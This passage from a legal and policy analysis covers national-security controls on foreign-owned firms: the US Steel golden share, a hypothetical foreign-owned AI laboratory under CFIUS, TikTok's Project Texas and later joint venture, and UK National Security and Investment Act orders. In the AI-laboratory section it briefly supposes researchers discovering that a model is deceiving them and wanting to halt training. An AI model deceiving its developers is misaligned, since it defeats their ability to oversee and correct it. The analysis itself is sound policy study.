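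- make major changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel.

While Trump is president, he or someone he designates gives or refuses consent. Afterwards, the Treasury and Commerce Departments hold the power, according to S&P Global (2025). The promised investment is about $11 billion by 2028. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the figure at $14 billion, which Pennsylvania lawmakers said included a new electric furnace, Fortune (2025) reported.

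The share has no expiry date, but the plant protections are temporary. US Steel may not close, idle or sell its Granite City works in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or its other sites before 18 June 2035. There are exceptions for temporary idling and natural disasters.

Lawyers disagree about how new the golden share is. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that the share does much the same job as many ordinary CFIUS terms, though he knew of no earlier case in which the government had received stock or required capital spending. The *Harvard Law Review* article says the two differ in practice, because an ordinary agreement sets fixed rules while a veto lets the company come back and argue that a particular closure makes sense. It also cites the analyst Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who thinks the government's means of enforcing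 the deal are "relatively weak".

### Granite City, September 2025

The first test came within three months, in early September 2025, when US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City and concentrate the work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Granite City employed about 800 people and had only processed slabs made elsewhere since US Steel shut down the plant's last working blast furnace in 2023. Lutnick called the company, and it reversed the decision, according to Paoli (2025).

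Accounts differ on whether the president used his veto. The *Harvard Law Review* article says that he did. The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (quoted in WTTW News, *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing*, 2025). In January 2026, US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denied that there had been a veto (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June 2026, on the deal's first anniversary, Lutnick indicated that the government had not needed to use the share, although he said it had influenced the company's decisions "a little bit" (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

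The White House version fits the other evidence best. The president seems never to have formally refused consent, because the company gave way when officials said he would. This was an easy choice for Nippon, since keeping 800 people at work for a while costs very little compared with the $14 billion purchase that a refusal to back down would have put at risk.

In a letter to US Steel's general counsel on 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) wrote that the golden share lets the president "ensure the company continues operating its United States-based production facilities". He designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under-secretary, to exercise the consent rights and appointed another Commerce official, David Shapiro, to the board.

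The original cause of the dispute has since gone, because customers wanted more steel and US Steel had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City by January 2026. Burritt accepted that he would need approval to close a plant but said he saw no reason to close one. In April he told Semafor that the golden share had not changed the company's strategy (*US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off*, 2026). A long slump in which Granite City lost money every month would be a harder test, but the company would only have to wait until June 2027 for that plant's protection to expire.

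The veto also affects people who never signed the agreement. Thomas Lenz, a lawyer who represents employers, worried in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* that the company's negotiators could promise the union something that the government would then forbid. The company and the union still reached a tentative four-year contract for about 11,200 workers, which the company announced on 19 November 2026 in *U. S. Steel and United Steelworkers Reach Tentative Agreement*.

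At Granite City, the US government forbade a foreign-owned business to halt work, and the company obeyed. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if two governments gave conflicting orders, because the plan to stop work was commercial and the Japanese government had not ordered it. If Japanese law had required the closure, Nippon would have faced penalties at home for keeping the plant open, and a phone call might not have been enough to prevent the closure.

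Granite City could also keep processing slabs only if it kept receiving them, and the other plants that made steel belonged to the same company. The government had bound the owner as well as the plant, because Nippon is itself a party to the security agreement and has promised to invest.

The golden share gives the government no matching power to close a plant. If the president decided that a US Steel furnace was dangerous, he could use the share to refuse consent to various company plans, but not to make the company shut the furnace down. He would need environmental or safety law to do that, as with any other American steelmaker.

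### An AI laboratory with a foreign owner

Suppose a Japanese company wants to buy an American AI laboratory, and CFIUS clears the sale on the usual terms. The model weights stay in Ohio, the parent's engineers cannot log in to the laboratory's systems, and an American security director sits on the board.

The parent can still stop the laboratory, because it owns the shares and appoints most of the directors, and the usual terms don't prevent it from closing a business it no longer wants. If Japan ordered the parent to halt its AI work worldwide, the parent could pass the order to the laboratory in Ohio, and the managers there would probably comply. A proxy agreement or a promise to supply the US government would make that harder. To forbid the halt outright, the US government would need something like its US Steel veto, covering any decision to idle the data centre or end a training run.

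Under a ban of that kind, if the laboratory's own researchers found that a model was deceiving them and wanted to stop training it, they might have to ask the government first. An exception for temporary idling, like the one for US Steel's plants, would probably cover a two-week pause but might not cover a decision to abandon the model.

On the usual terms, Washington cannot order the laboratory to stop. The agreement protects the weights from the parent, and the laboratory is complying with it. Officials could threaten to reopen the deal, but the safe harbor bars them from doing so unless somebody has lied or broken a term. Suppose CFIUS cleared the sale in 2026, when the laboratory's best model was a decent programming assistant, and in 2028 the laboratory trained one that could design a pathogen. The new danger would not by itself let the Committee demand a power it had not thought to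 ask for. The company might agree to change the contract, as the parties to some agreements do (CFIUS recorded four material changes in 2025), but the government's best chance to insist on that power is before it approves the sale.

### A minority investor, or no foreign investor

Suppose the laboratory stays American and a foreign fund buys 5% of it. If the fund gets an observer seat on the board or access to unpublished research, CFIUS may well have jurisdiction. It would naturally respond by restricting the fund, taking away its seat, cutting off its access to the research and requiring notice before it buys more.

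The statute allows an agreement with any party to the transaction, so the Committee could in principle ask the laboratory itself to accept a power to halt. But such a power would have little connection to the risk that a 5% investor creates, because the fund cannot run the laboratory or copy its weights. The laboratory could also easily avoid the condition by turning down the fund's money and finding an American investor. A fund that bought 5% with no board seat, no inside information and no say in decisions would normally be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

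Section 721 does not apply to a laboratory with no foreign investor, because there is no transaction to review. This is true even if the laboratory has foreign customers and foreign engineers, and however dangerous its model is. The government would have to rely on other law. The directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 rested on export controls, and the House's AI Kill Switch Act would create a shutdown power that does not depend on who owns the company.

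CFIUS's jurisdiction depends on foreign investment and takes little account of how dangerous the work is. If two laboratories trained equally capable models and a foreign company was buying only one of them, the Committee could negotiate a power to halt that laboratory's work but would have no authority over the other.

### What a clause on halting would need

Section 721 could allow such a clause. It lets CFIUS enter into or impose "any agreement or condition" that mitigates a risk from the deal, if the agreement resolves the security concern, is effective, and allows the government to monitor compliance. CFIUS would have to justify the clause by reference to the foreign owner. It might argue, for example, that a parent under pressure from its home government could secretly change how the model behaved, and that the United States needed a way to switch the model off while it investigated.

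A halt clause would have to specify who can order the laboratory to stop, on what grounds, and how quickly it must obey. It would also have to specify whether the order covers training, serving existing models to customers, or both, because the laboratory could stop one and continue the other. Someone independent, such as CFIUS's third-party monitors, would need access to the machines to confirm that they had stopped. If the parent company had its own copy of the weights abroad, it would also have to promise to stop using that copy, but its home government might forbid it to keep that promise.

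Once the companies had signed, refusing to halt would breach the agreement, leading to fines and a reopened review. TikTok offered the US government a limited power of this kind in its talks with CFIUS.

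## Why the US government rejected Project Texas, and the joint venture that followed

TikTok sent the US government its last draft of the Project Texas agreement in August 2022, but the government never signed it. The draft combined a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), with code checks by the American cloud company Oracle and a limited government power to suspend the platform. Congress instead passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose the American market. When the sale closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept the algorithm and just under a fifth of the new company.

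The government's reasons for rejecting the agreement became public because TikTok challenged the law, and officials had to explain in sworn statements why the agreement would not have been enough. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recorded both sides' arguments in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, its ruling of 6 December 2024.

### The government's objections and TikTok's answers

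The talks began as a CFIUS review of ByteDance's purchase of the video app Musical.ly, which it made before relaunching TikTok in the United States in 2018. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind American TikTok. TikTok sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so that the company and the Biden administration could negotiate. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls with officials and nine written presentations.

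US officials thought they would be unable to tell whether TikTok was keeping its promises. They could see little of what the Chinese government was doing and had too few resources to monitor the company, so they doubted they could deter it from breaking the agreement.

TikTok's answer was that Oracle would review the source code. The draft gave Oracle 180 days for its initial review, and TikTok's witness said that standard industry methods could streamline the work. The government did not dispute the timetable, but after long technical discussions with Oracle, it doubted that even a company of that size could review the code well enough. It added that China could exert influence through the platform's commercial features even if Oracle checked every line. An inspector who read the code for a shopping feature, for example, might not learn why TikTok's managers had chosen to favour one seller.

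Some data about American users would also have still gone to China, because the draft let ByteDance receive users' public data and some other categories. TikTok said anonymising data would deal with the risk. The government accepted that the draft provided for anonymisation but thought someone could get around it.

The government also objected that ByteDance's leaders could still direct the American business, and that the draft assumed they would have extensive contact with the American executives. TikTok replied that USDS staff worked apart from its other employees. They installed the recommendation engine, the software that picks each user's next video, and signed off on any decision to promote or demote a video in the United States. But TikTok's own witnesses said that ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code", including the recommendation engine's code.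 USDS could check the code it received, but it relied on ByteDance's engineers to write it.

The plan therefore depended on USDS staff refusing improper requests, but the government predicted that they "would not resist demands to comply" even if they knew that Beijing was behind the pressure. TikTok again pointed to the separation between USDS and the rest of the company, and the draft let the government approve the unit's key managers, much as it approves proxy holders at a defence contractor. But the contractor must be able to survive without its parent, whereas TikTok told the court that an entirely new team of engineers would need years to learn the app's code.

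A good record would not have proved that USDS could be trusted. The US Department of Justice argued in its *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) that China would have an incentive to exploit TikTok at moments of extreme importance. If that is right, USDS could behave perfectly for five years and still give in to Chinese pressure at such a moment.

The government's case rested largely on prediction. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but said that ByteDance and TikTok had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. The judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at Beijing's direction.

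The court did not decide which side had judged Project Texas correctly. It held that the two sides disagreed about how much protection the measures would give, and that this was a national security judgement for Congress and the president. To win on this point, TikTok had to show that its agreement would work as well as a sale, or almost as well. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what worried the government, but only weak evidence that Project Texas would have failed.

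### A large power with narrow triggers

TikTok and the US government disagreed about the extent of the government's power to suspend the platform. TikTok called it a "kill switch", and its witness described a "unilateral remedy" larger than any in other CFIUS mitigation agreements. The government called it a "temporary stop", and its witness said officials had nothing "resembling complete discretion to shut down the TikTok platform" based on their own assessment of the risk.

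Both descriptions can be true, because TikTok was talking about how much the government could stop and the government was talking about when it could do so. A single government instruction could have taken a service with about 170 million monthly American users offline, whether or not TikTok agreed. But the government could not have given that instruction whenever it liked. TikTok's witness said it could do so if the company ran unreviewed source code or broke the rules for handling protected data, meaning the American user data that ByteDance was not allowed to receive.

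Suppose American intelligence agencies learned that Beijing had told ByteDance to favour certain videos before an election. ByteDance's engineers had made the change in an ordinary update, which Oracle had reviewed and found nothing wrong with. TikTok would have run only reviewed code and moved no protected data, so neither of those triggers for suspension would have applied. Yet a harmless bug fix rushed out without review might have given the government grounds to suspend the whole platform.

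The triggers also depended on somebody noticing a breach, and a government that cannot monitor a company will often not know when it is entitled to stop it. The D.C. Circuit cited both the limited scope of the power to stop TikTok and the government's inability to monitor the company when it explained why officials found that power inadequate.

Wider triggers would have solved the problem of scope, but they might have created a constitutional problem. The court said that entangling the government in the daily operations of a major communications platform "would raise its own set of First Amendment questions". The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, and the government had conceded that choosing which videos to show is a form of speech. The judges compared the arrangement to one that the Supreme Court struck down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which postal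 officials held back certain political mail from abroad until the addressee asked for it. An official who can switch off a platform could likewise threaten to do so to influence what it shows.

The court made this remark to explain why a sale was the better remedy for free speech, since a sale would end Chinese control without giving American officials a continuing role. It did not rule that the stop would have been unlawful. Still, the remark matters for drafting a halt clause, because a clause that lets officials act on their own assessment of danger is more useful to them but harder to defend in court. This free-speech problem does not arise for a steel mill, but it could for an AI unit that answers questions from the public. It would probably be less of a problem for an order that only ended a training run.

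### The 2024 law and the night TikTok went dark

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024. Its central provision bars TikTok's suppliers from offering the app in an app store or hosting it on their servers for users in the United States. Suppliers that break the ban face penalties of up to $5,000 per American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The law gave the government a way to take TikTok offline without TikTok's cooperation.

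The ban does not apply after a "qualified divestiture", a sale that meets two conditions. The president must determine, after consulting the relevant agencies, that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app. He must also determine that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. Under the law, such a relationship includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data. Project Texas would have failed the second condition, because ByteDance would have written the recommendation code and received some of the data.

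TikTok (2024) argued in its petition to the D.C. Circuit that the law offered no real choice between selling and closing. It said that its engineers would need ByteDance's software tools to keep the platform working, and that the law prohibited using them. The judges answered that the 270 days the law allowed was a substantial amount of time, and that ByteDance could still lift the ban by selling later.

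The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 in an unsigned 9–0 decision, as Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) reported. The D.C. Circuit had relied on both China's ability to collect Americans' data and the risk that it would manipulate what they saw, but the Supreme Court relied mainly on data collection. It described the law as "a conditional ban" that would last until a sale ended Chinese control, and found it not substantially broader than necessary to prevent China from collecting the data.

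TikTok switched off its American service on 18 January, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. A few hours later Donald Trump, who was due to take office on 20 January, promised more time, and the service soon came back. He then issued five orders extending the deadline, each telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The law allowed only one extension of 90 days, and only if there was evidence of significant progress towards a sale, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*.

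Congress had in effect halted TikTok by making it too risky for other companies to serve the app. It could not control how long the halt lasted, because the incoming president could remove the risk by promising not to punish them. The ban remained law throughout 2025, and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but TikTok kept running.

### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, announced on 22 January 2026 that the deal was complete. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX are its three managing investors, with 15% each, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal*. ByteDance has 19.9%. The remaining 35.1% belongs to a group that includes Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Technologies, and affiliates of the investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic.

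ByteDance's stake is just below the 20% at which the law automatically treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. But the law also covers a company subject to a Chinese owner's direction, however small the stake, so a stake below 20% does not by itself exempt the company.

*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by Ballou on behalf of opponents of the deal, quotes the main terms from the venture's announcement. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which will "retrain, test, and update" it on American users' data. ByteDance's existing American subsidiaries run advertising, marketing and e-commerce, and they keep the American app working with TikTok elsewhere. Shou Chew, the chief executive of ByteDance's global TikTok business, sits on the venture's board and votes on its budget, strategy and senior appointments.

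Jain writes in *Meta's TikTok Threat Just Became Bigger Than Oracle* that the venture oversees data protection, algorithm security and content moderation, while Oracle supplies the cloud servers and acts as "trusted security partner". She notes that ByteDance kept the operations that bring in revenue.

| Feature | Project Texas, as TikTok proposed it in August 2022 | Joint venture of January 2026 |
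| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | ByteDance owns USDS through subsidiaries | ByteDance owns 19.9%; Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX own 15% each |
| Management | The government approves key USDS managers | The venture has its own board, which includes the head of global TikTok; no government approval of managers announced |
| User data | Oracle stores it in the United States; ByteDance can receive some categories | Oracle stores it in the United States; the venture oversees its protection |
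| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns and develops it; USDS installs it | ByteDance owns and licenses it; the venture retrains, tests and updates it |
| Promotion and moderation of videos | USDS signs off on promotion and demotion | The venture decides on moderation |
| Advertising and e-commerce | ByteDance's group runs them | ByteDance's American subsidiaries run them |
| Oracle | Host and code inspector | Host, security partner and part-owner |
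| Government power to suspend the platform | Yes, in specified circumstances | None in the published terms |

The sale greatly reduced ByteDance's legal power over the company that holds the data, but it changed much less about the technology, since ByteDance still owns the algorithm. Oracle's position has become more awkward because it now owns 15% of the platform it protects, and a serious security finding could cost it money. Under Project Texas, it would have inspected a platform owned by someone else.

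The US government gave up a contractual power to stop the platform, or at least has not announced one. AsiaOne's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (2026) noted in July that ByteDance has disclosed few details of the deal, so an unpublished agreement could contain such a power. If none does, the government's main recourse is still the 2024 law, which does not apply as long as the president's finding of a qualified divestiture stands. The law's definition explains how a president makes that finding but not whether a later president could withdraw it.

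The government may also have influence that isn't written into any contract. Trump wrote that he had "helped" to save TikTok and called its new owners "Great American Patriots". If a president asked investors like these to take the app down for a week, they might agree even if the law didn't require it, as a defence contractor's proxy holders might. But investors chosen for their closeness to one president might be less willing to help the next one.

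ByteDance can no longer order the American company to stop. ByteDance might try to withdraw the licence or end its technical help, and the damage would depend on the licence terms and on how well the venture could maintain the software alone. China's export controls on the algorithm also gave Beijing a say in the sale, and Trump publicly thanked President Xi for "ultimately, approving the Deal".

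### How separate the companies are in practice

The evidence on Project Texas is mixed, partly because TikTok carried out only some of it, without a signed agreement. TikTok claimed before the D.C. Circuit that Oracle had full access to the source code, and that USDS and Oracle reviewed updates from ByteDance's other employees. In December 2022, four months after it submitted the final draft, TikTok had to admit that ByteDance employees had accessed journalists' data. In March 2023 a former employee, who asked to remain anonymous, took concerns about user data to Congress.

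The most detailed account of the joint venture comes from another former employee, who worked for one of ByteDance's American companies and joined the *Tan v. Trump* lawsuit as "John Doe". Doe alleges in the filing that the venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's. Doe also alleges that it uses ByteDance's legal, human resources, privacy and audit staff, and its expense and internal collaboration software.

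Doe's side makes a more serious claim, that ByteDance still sees aggregated American data, meaning totals and patterns across many users. According to the filing, the venture's data scientists are mostly new and inexperienced, so they work with ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of American user data, and the results often go back to ByteDance for testing and debugging. The filing does not show that ByteDance regularly sees individual records, although one petitioner fears that it has received his.

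The filing says the two companies also approve new features together, including one that collects users' precise location by GPS. It adds that the American app stores still list a ByteDance subsidiary as the app's publisher, and that Apple uses the same identification number for the app in the United States as in Russia, Iraq and other countries.

Anyone can check the app store listing, but it proves less than the petitioners suggest. Two companies can share an app while the servers behind it keep their data and recommendations apart. Doe's account of what happened inside the company matters more and is harder to verify. He also has a personal interest in the case, since he lost his job in the reorganisation and owns ByteDance stock, which he says lost value because of the cheap sale.

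Later reporting supports part of his account. Politico found in October 2026 that American employees still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features, moderation and detecting dangerous content, according to Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), a French summary of the investigation. They still used Lark, ByteDance's messaging software, although they had been told not to send sensitive information through certain internal tools. The company said it maintained specific protections for its data and algorithm. Menow points out that the investigation found no proof that the Chinese authorities had access to American users' data or directly controlled TikTok's recommendations.

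The two workforces therefore probably still cooperate closely. The claim that American data regularly reaches ByteDance rests mainly on Doe, and nobody has publicly shown that the data reaches the Chinese state. The cooperation itself matters for a halt order because, if the American company cannot maintain the app without ByteDance's engineers, a Chinese order telling them to stop work could gradually degrade a platform that ByteDance no longer controls.

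The new arrangement also makes American TikTok dependent on Oracle's servers, so an American company can disrupt the app, even by accident. Soon after the sale, users complained of irrelevant foreign videos, failed searches and videos that seemed to have no viewers, and the venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre.

### *Tan v. Trump* and the questions from Congress

Two California software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, sued the president and the attorney general on 5 March 2026. Tan owns shares in Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and Reid owns shares in Meta, which owns Instagram. They say the deal hurt their investments by letting an unlawful competitor survive. Reid also has a TikTok account and fears for his data.

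Their main argument is that the licensed algorithm, the commercial work that ByteDance kept and Chew's board seat all amount to an operational relationship. Trump's order of 25 September 2025, which approved the outline of the sale, stated instead that the sale would give the venture control of operating the algorithm and rule out any operational relationship. On that reading, ByteDance owns the algorithm but takes no part in running it.

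A one-off licence could perhaps fit the president's reading. But if Doe's account is right, ByteDance engineers regularly help to maintain the system, which is much harder to reconcile with the law's words, "any cooperation".

The petitioners also criticise how the government chose the buyers. They say it turned away a $20 billion bid led by the businessman Frank McCourt in favour of a $14 billion sale to investors with financial or political ties to Trump. Senator Mark Warner raised similar concerns in a letter to the Treasury on 17 March, as O'Dwyer's reported in *Ex-Reps Crowley, Denham Handle 'New' TikTok* (2026). According to the article, the new owners are paying the Treasury a $10 billion fee for approval of the deal. Warner called the process "opaque, uncompetitive, and ad hoc".

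The D.C. Circuit has so far ruled only on procedure. In its *Tan v. Trump April 29 Per Curiam Order* (2026), it ruled on the petitioners' request to amend their case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the judges let Doe join under a pseudonym but refused for now to speed up the case.

On 21 May the government asked the court to dismiss the case without reaching the merits. It said the petitioners had missed the law's 90-day deadline, because the last decision they could challenge was the September order. It also argued that shareholders cannot sue over harm to the companies they own, and that Doe lost his job because of someone else's decision. The petitioners replied that the deadline ran from the completed deal in January, and that Reid's data was at risk whatever happened to his shares.

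On 20 July the court left the request to dismiss to the judges who will hear the main case, and the lawsuit was still open in mid-November. The petitioners want the court to declare the extensions and the approval of the sale unlawful and to order the attorney general to investigate. They do not ask it to shut TikTok down, but if the judges decided that no qualified divestiture had taken place, Apple, Google and Oracle could again face the penalties that led TikTok to go offline in January 2025.

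Congress has had little success getting answers from the company. As of July, the venture's chief security officer, Will Farrell, was due to testify before the House Select Committee on China on 15 September. TikTok later withdrew from a session at which he was to speak, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, which was relaying a report by the American news site *The Information*. The company's representatives are now due at a public committee roundtable on 15 December 2026, where lawmakers plan to ask how much influence China has over the algorithm.

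## Conditions under the UK National Security and Investment Act

Project Texas never became binding because the US government would not sign it. The United Kingdom can impose a ring-fence without a signed agreement. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a minister can allow a takeover but order the parties to meet security conditions, and breaking those conditions without a reasonable excuse is a crime. The minister can also block the takeover or make the buyer sell. The Act calls each of these orders a final order.

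The Act gives these decisions to the Secretary of State. By mid-2026, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, was making them in practice, according to *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* by Scott (2026), a legal scholar at Glasgow. Scott also notes that the Act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones.

### From an acquisition to a final order

The process starts with a "trigger event", when somebody gains control of a business or an asset. A buyer gains control of a business when its share of the equity or votes rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also gains control if its votes let it pass or block resolutions, or if it becomes able to materially influence the business's policy.

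Control of an asset requires much less. A person only has to acquire a right to use the asset, or to use it more than before. Assets include land, equipment, algorithms, software and other commercially valuable information, a category that almost certainly covers model weights. Such information counts only if someone uses it in connection with activities in the United Kingdom or supplies to people there.

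Ministers have used the Act's broad scope. In the regime's first year, the law firm Covington (2022) noted that the government was willing to review licensing agreements as well as mergers. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) includes an order about a company that gained control of a battery storage site when it received an electricity generation licence.

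The minister can call in a trigger event for a full assessment if the minister reasonably suspects that it has happened or is on the way, and that it may create a risk to national security. The minister can call in each trigger event only once. After a deal has closed, the minister must do so within six months of learning about it, and normally within five years of the event. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer needed approval and closed the deal without it.

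The assessment lasts 30 working days. The minister can extend it by another 45, and then further if the buyer agrees. Time the government spends waiting for information it has demanded does not count.

During the assessment, the minister can make an interim order to prevent the parties from undermining the final decision. According to the explanatory notes to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, such an order might stop them from completing the deal or make them reverse steps already taken to merge the businesses. At an AI laboratory, it could stop the buyer from copying the model weights to its own servers before the minister decides whether it may own them.

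The minister must then either clear the deal or make a final order. Before making an order, the minister must consider any arguments the parties put forward and be satisfied that a trigger event has probably happened, or would happen if the parties carried out their plans, and that it has created or would create a risk to national security. The minister must also reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate for preventing, remedying or mitigating that risk.

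A final order lasts until the date it sets or until the minister revokes it. The minister must keep it under review and can vary it. The companies can ask for changes, but the minister need not consider the request if nothing material has changed.

### AI as a sensitive sector

Buyers must notify the government before making an acquisition that crosses one of the share or voting thresholds in any of 17 sensitive areas of the economy. These include artificial intelligence, computing hardware, data infrastructure and quantum technologies. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void. An investor who gains only material influence over an AI company's policy does not have to notify the government, but the minister can still call the deal in.

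The government plans to narrow the AI category. In its consultation response, the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), it promised to limit the duty to notify to businesses that create or modify AI systems. The duty would no longer cover most companies that only use AI under licence. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not promise one. The change still needed legislation in late September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

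A developer that trains its own models would still fall within the narrower category. The government also intends to exempt certain internal reorganisations, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), so a multinational that only moved its British unit from one subsidiary to another might not have to notify.

### What section 26 allows

Section 26 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* allows a final order to impose a very broad range of terms. An order can require people "to do, or not to do, particular things" and forbid them to disclose its contents. It can also appoint someone to "conduct or supervise the conduct of activities", with whatever powers the order specifies.

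The appointed person can therefore manage as well as inspect. For example, the minister could put someone in charge of an AI unit's data centre, with the power to decide who enters the building and which programs run there. The section refers to "activities" rather than a whole business, but it does not limit how many activities one order can cover.

Inside the United Kingdom, an order can bind anyone. It can control what people do abroad only if they are:

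- British nationals;
- individuals who ordinarily live in the United Kingdom;
- companies or other bodies formed under the law of any part of the United Kingdom; or
- carrying on business in the United Kingdom.

Suppose state B in the running example is the United Kingdom, and the unit is a British company. An order could stop the unit from running its model on rented machines in a third country, and could stop a British engineer from helping it. It is harder for an order to cover the parent's copy of the weights in A. If the parent sells to British customers itself, the order can cover what it does with that copy. If only the unit trades in Britain, the parent can argue that it does not carry on business there, and a court would have to decide whether owning the unit counts as doing so.

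### Prison, fines and injunctions

Breaking an interim or final order is punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. Anyone bound by the order can commit the offence, whatever their nationality and wherever in the world they act. If a company commits it with an officer's consent or because of an officer's neglect, the officer is guilty too. Officers here include people whose rights in the company let them materially influence its policy.

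The minister can impose a financial penalty instead of leaving the case to prosecutors, but must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the offence took place. For a business, the maximum fixed penalty is the higher of £10 million and 5% of worldwide turnover. The minister can add a daily penalty of up to the higher of £200,000 and 0.1% of turnover.

The maximum penalty depends on whom the order binds, because turnover includes the businesses that the offender owns but not the business that owns the offender. A British unit with sales of £100 million would face a penalty of at most £10 million and a further £200,000 a day. If the order also bound its parent, whose group had sales of £20 billion, the parent could face up to £1 billion and a further £20 million a day.

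The minister can also ask a court for an injunction, even against someone outside the UK. An injunction against a parent with no property or staff in Britain might achieve little unless a court in A agreed to enforce it. The unit's managers, however, live where British police can arrest them. A company can sometimes treat a fine as a business expense, so the threat of five years in prison for its managers is probably a stronger deterrent.

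The Act excuses people who have a "reasonable excuse" for breaking an order, but does not specify whether a contrary command from another government would count as one.

### Conditions for telecoms companies

The two Vodafone orders are the closest British equivalents to the American security agreements. The first concerned a strategic agreement that gave e&, the telecoms group of the United Arab Emirates, material influence over Vodafone's policy. According to the UK Government's notice *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (2024), the minister's order of 24 January 2024 required a National Security Committee to oversee Vodafone's sensitive work. It also set requirements for the membership of Vodafone's board and its committees and for what those committees do. The companies must notify the government if they change or end their agreement.

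The second order, of 9 May 2024, allowed Vodafone to merge its British network with Three, owned by the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison. According to the UK Government's *Merger between Hutchison 3G UK Holdings Limited and Vodafone Limited* (2024), the merged company also had to set up a National Security Committee, with a technical group to monitor cyber, physical and staff security. Both had to report regularly to the government. An outside auditor approved by the government would review the company's plans for combining the two networks. The order also set further governance arrangements that the notice does not describe.

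The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of CK Hutchison’s 49% stake in Vodafone Three Holdings Limited* (2024) records that the government published a variation of the order in July 2026, when Vodafone was buying out CK Hutchison's stake. The minister could therefore adapt the ring-fence to a new ownership structure instead of starting again.

BT had to create a similar committee when the Indian group Bharti bought 24.5% of the company. None of these published terms mentions a government observer on the board. The first Vodafone order sets requirements for the board that could conceivably include one, but the notice does not list them.

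### Chips, quantum technology and data

The government's list of orders up to April 2026 includes no well-known developer of large AI models. It does include several companies that make or design things close to AI:

- Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory. In late 2022 the minister ordered Nexperia, which had raised its stake from 14% to 100%, to sell at least 86%. Nexperia's owner was itself partly owned by the Chinese state.
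- Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), which designs chips for USB connections. In late 2024 the minister ordered a buyer backed by Chinese state funds to sell its 80.2% stake. The next buyer, Willow Vision, received a final order of its own in July 2026, which the minister varied a month later, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026).
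- Oxford Nanoscience, whose very cold equipment is used in quantum research. In 2025 the minister required it to keep manufacturing in and supplying from the United Kingdom after its sale to the American-owned QD Oxford.
- Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company that the American firm IonQ bought.
- Agile Analog, a chip designer in which Delin Ventures bought a further 48.9%.

The list also includes orders on the mobile company Truphone and on ESCO Maritime Solutions' purchase of Ultra PMES. These two orders and the ones on Oxford Ionics and Agile Analog were probably approvals with conditions. By June 2026 the government had blocked only five deals, all with Chinese or Hong Kong buyers, and had forced three sales, according to Mondaq's *UK Blocks Acquisition Of Communications Business On National Security Grounds* (2026). Two of the forced sales were the chip cases above, and the third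 was the sale of Upp, a broadband company whose ultimate owners included Russians under sanctions.

Final orders now usually approve deals with conditions. In the year to March 2026, eight of the nine orders let the deal proceed (National Law Review, *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report*, 2026). Typical conditions include keeping capabilities and supply in Britain, securing information, and limiting transfers of data or intellectual property.

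Some recent orders concern personal data. In December 2025 the minister let a Hong Kong company increase its stake in Investigo, a recruitment firm, subject to rules on handling data. On 7 October 2026 the minister imposed conditions on Gumtree, a classified advertising website that a subsidiary of the Chinese company 58.com had bought two years earlier. Gumtree must keep its existing data protections and set up a Data Security Committee, according to Mayer Brown's *From Classified Materials To Classified Adverts* (2026). An AI company with a popular chatbot holds far more revealing information than a classifieds site, so the minister could easily justify similar conditions for it.

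### What the public can learn about an order

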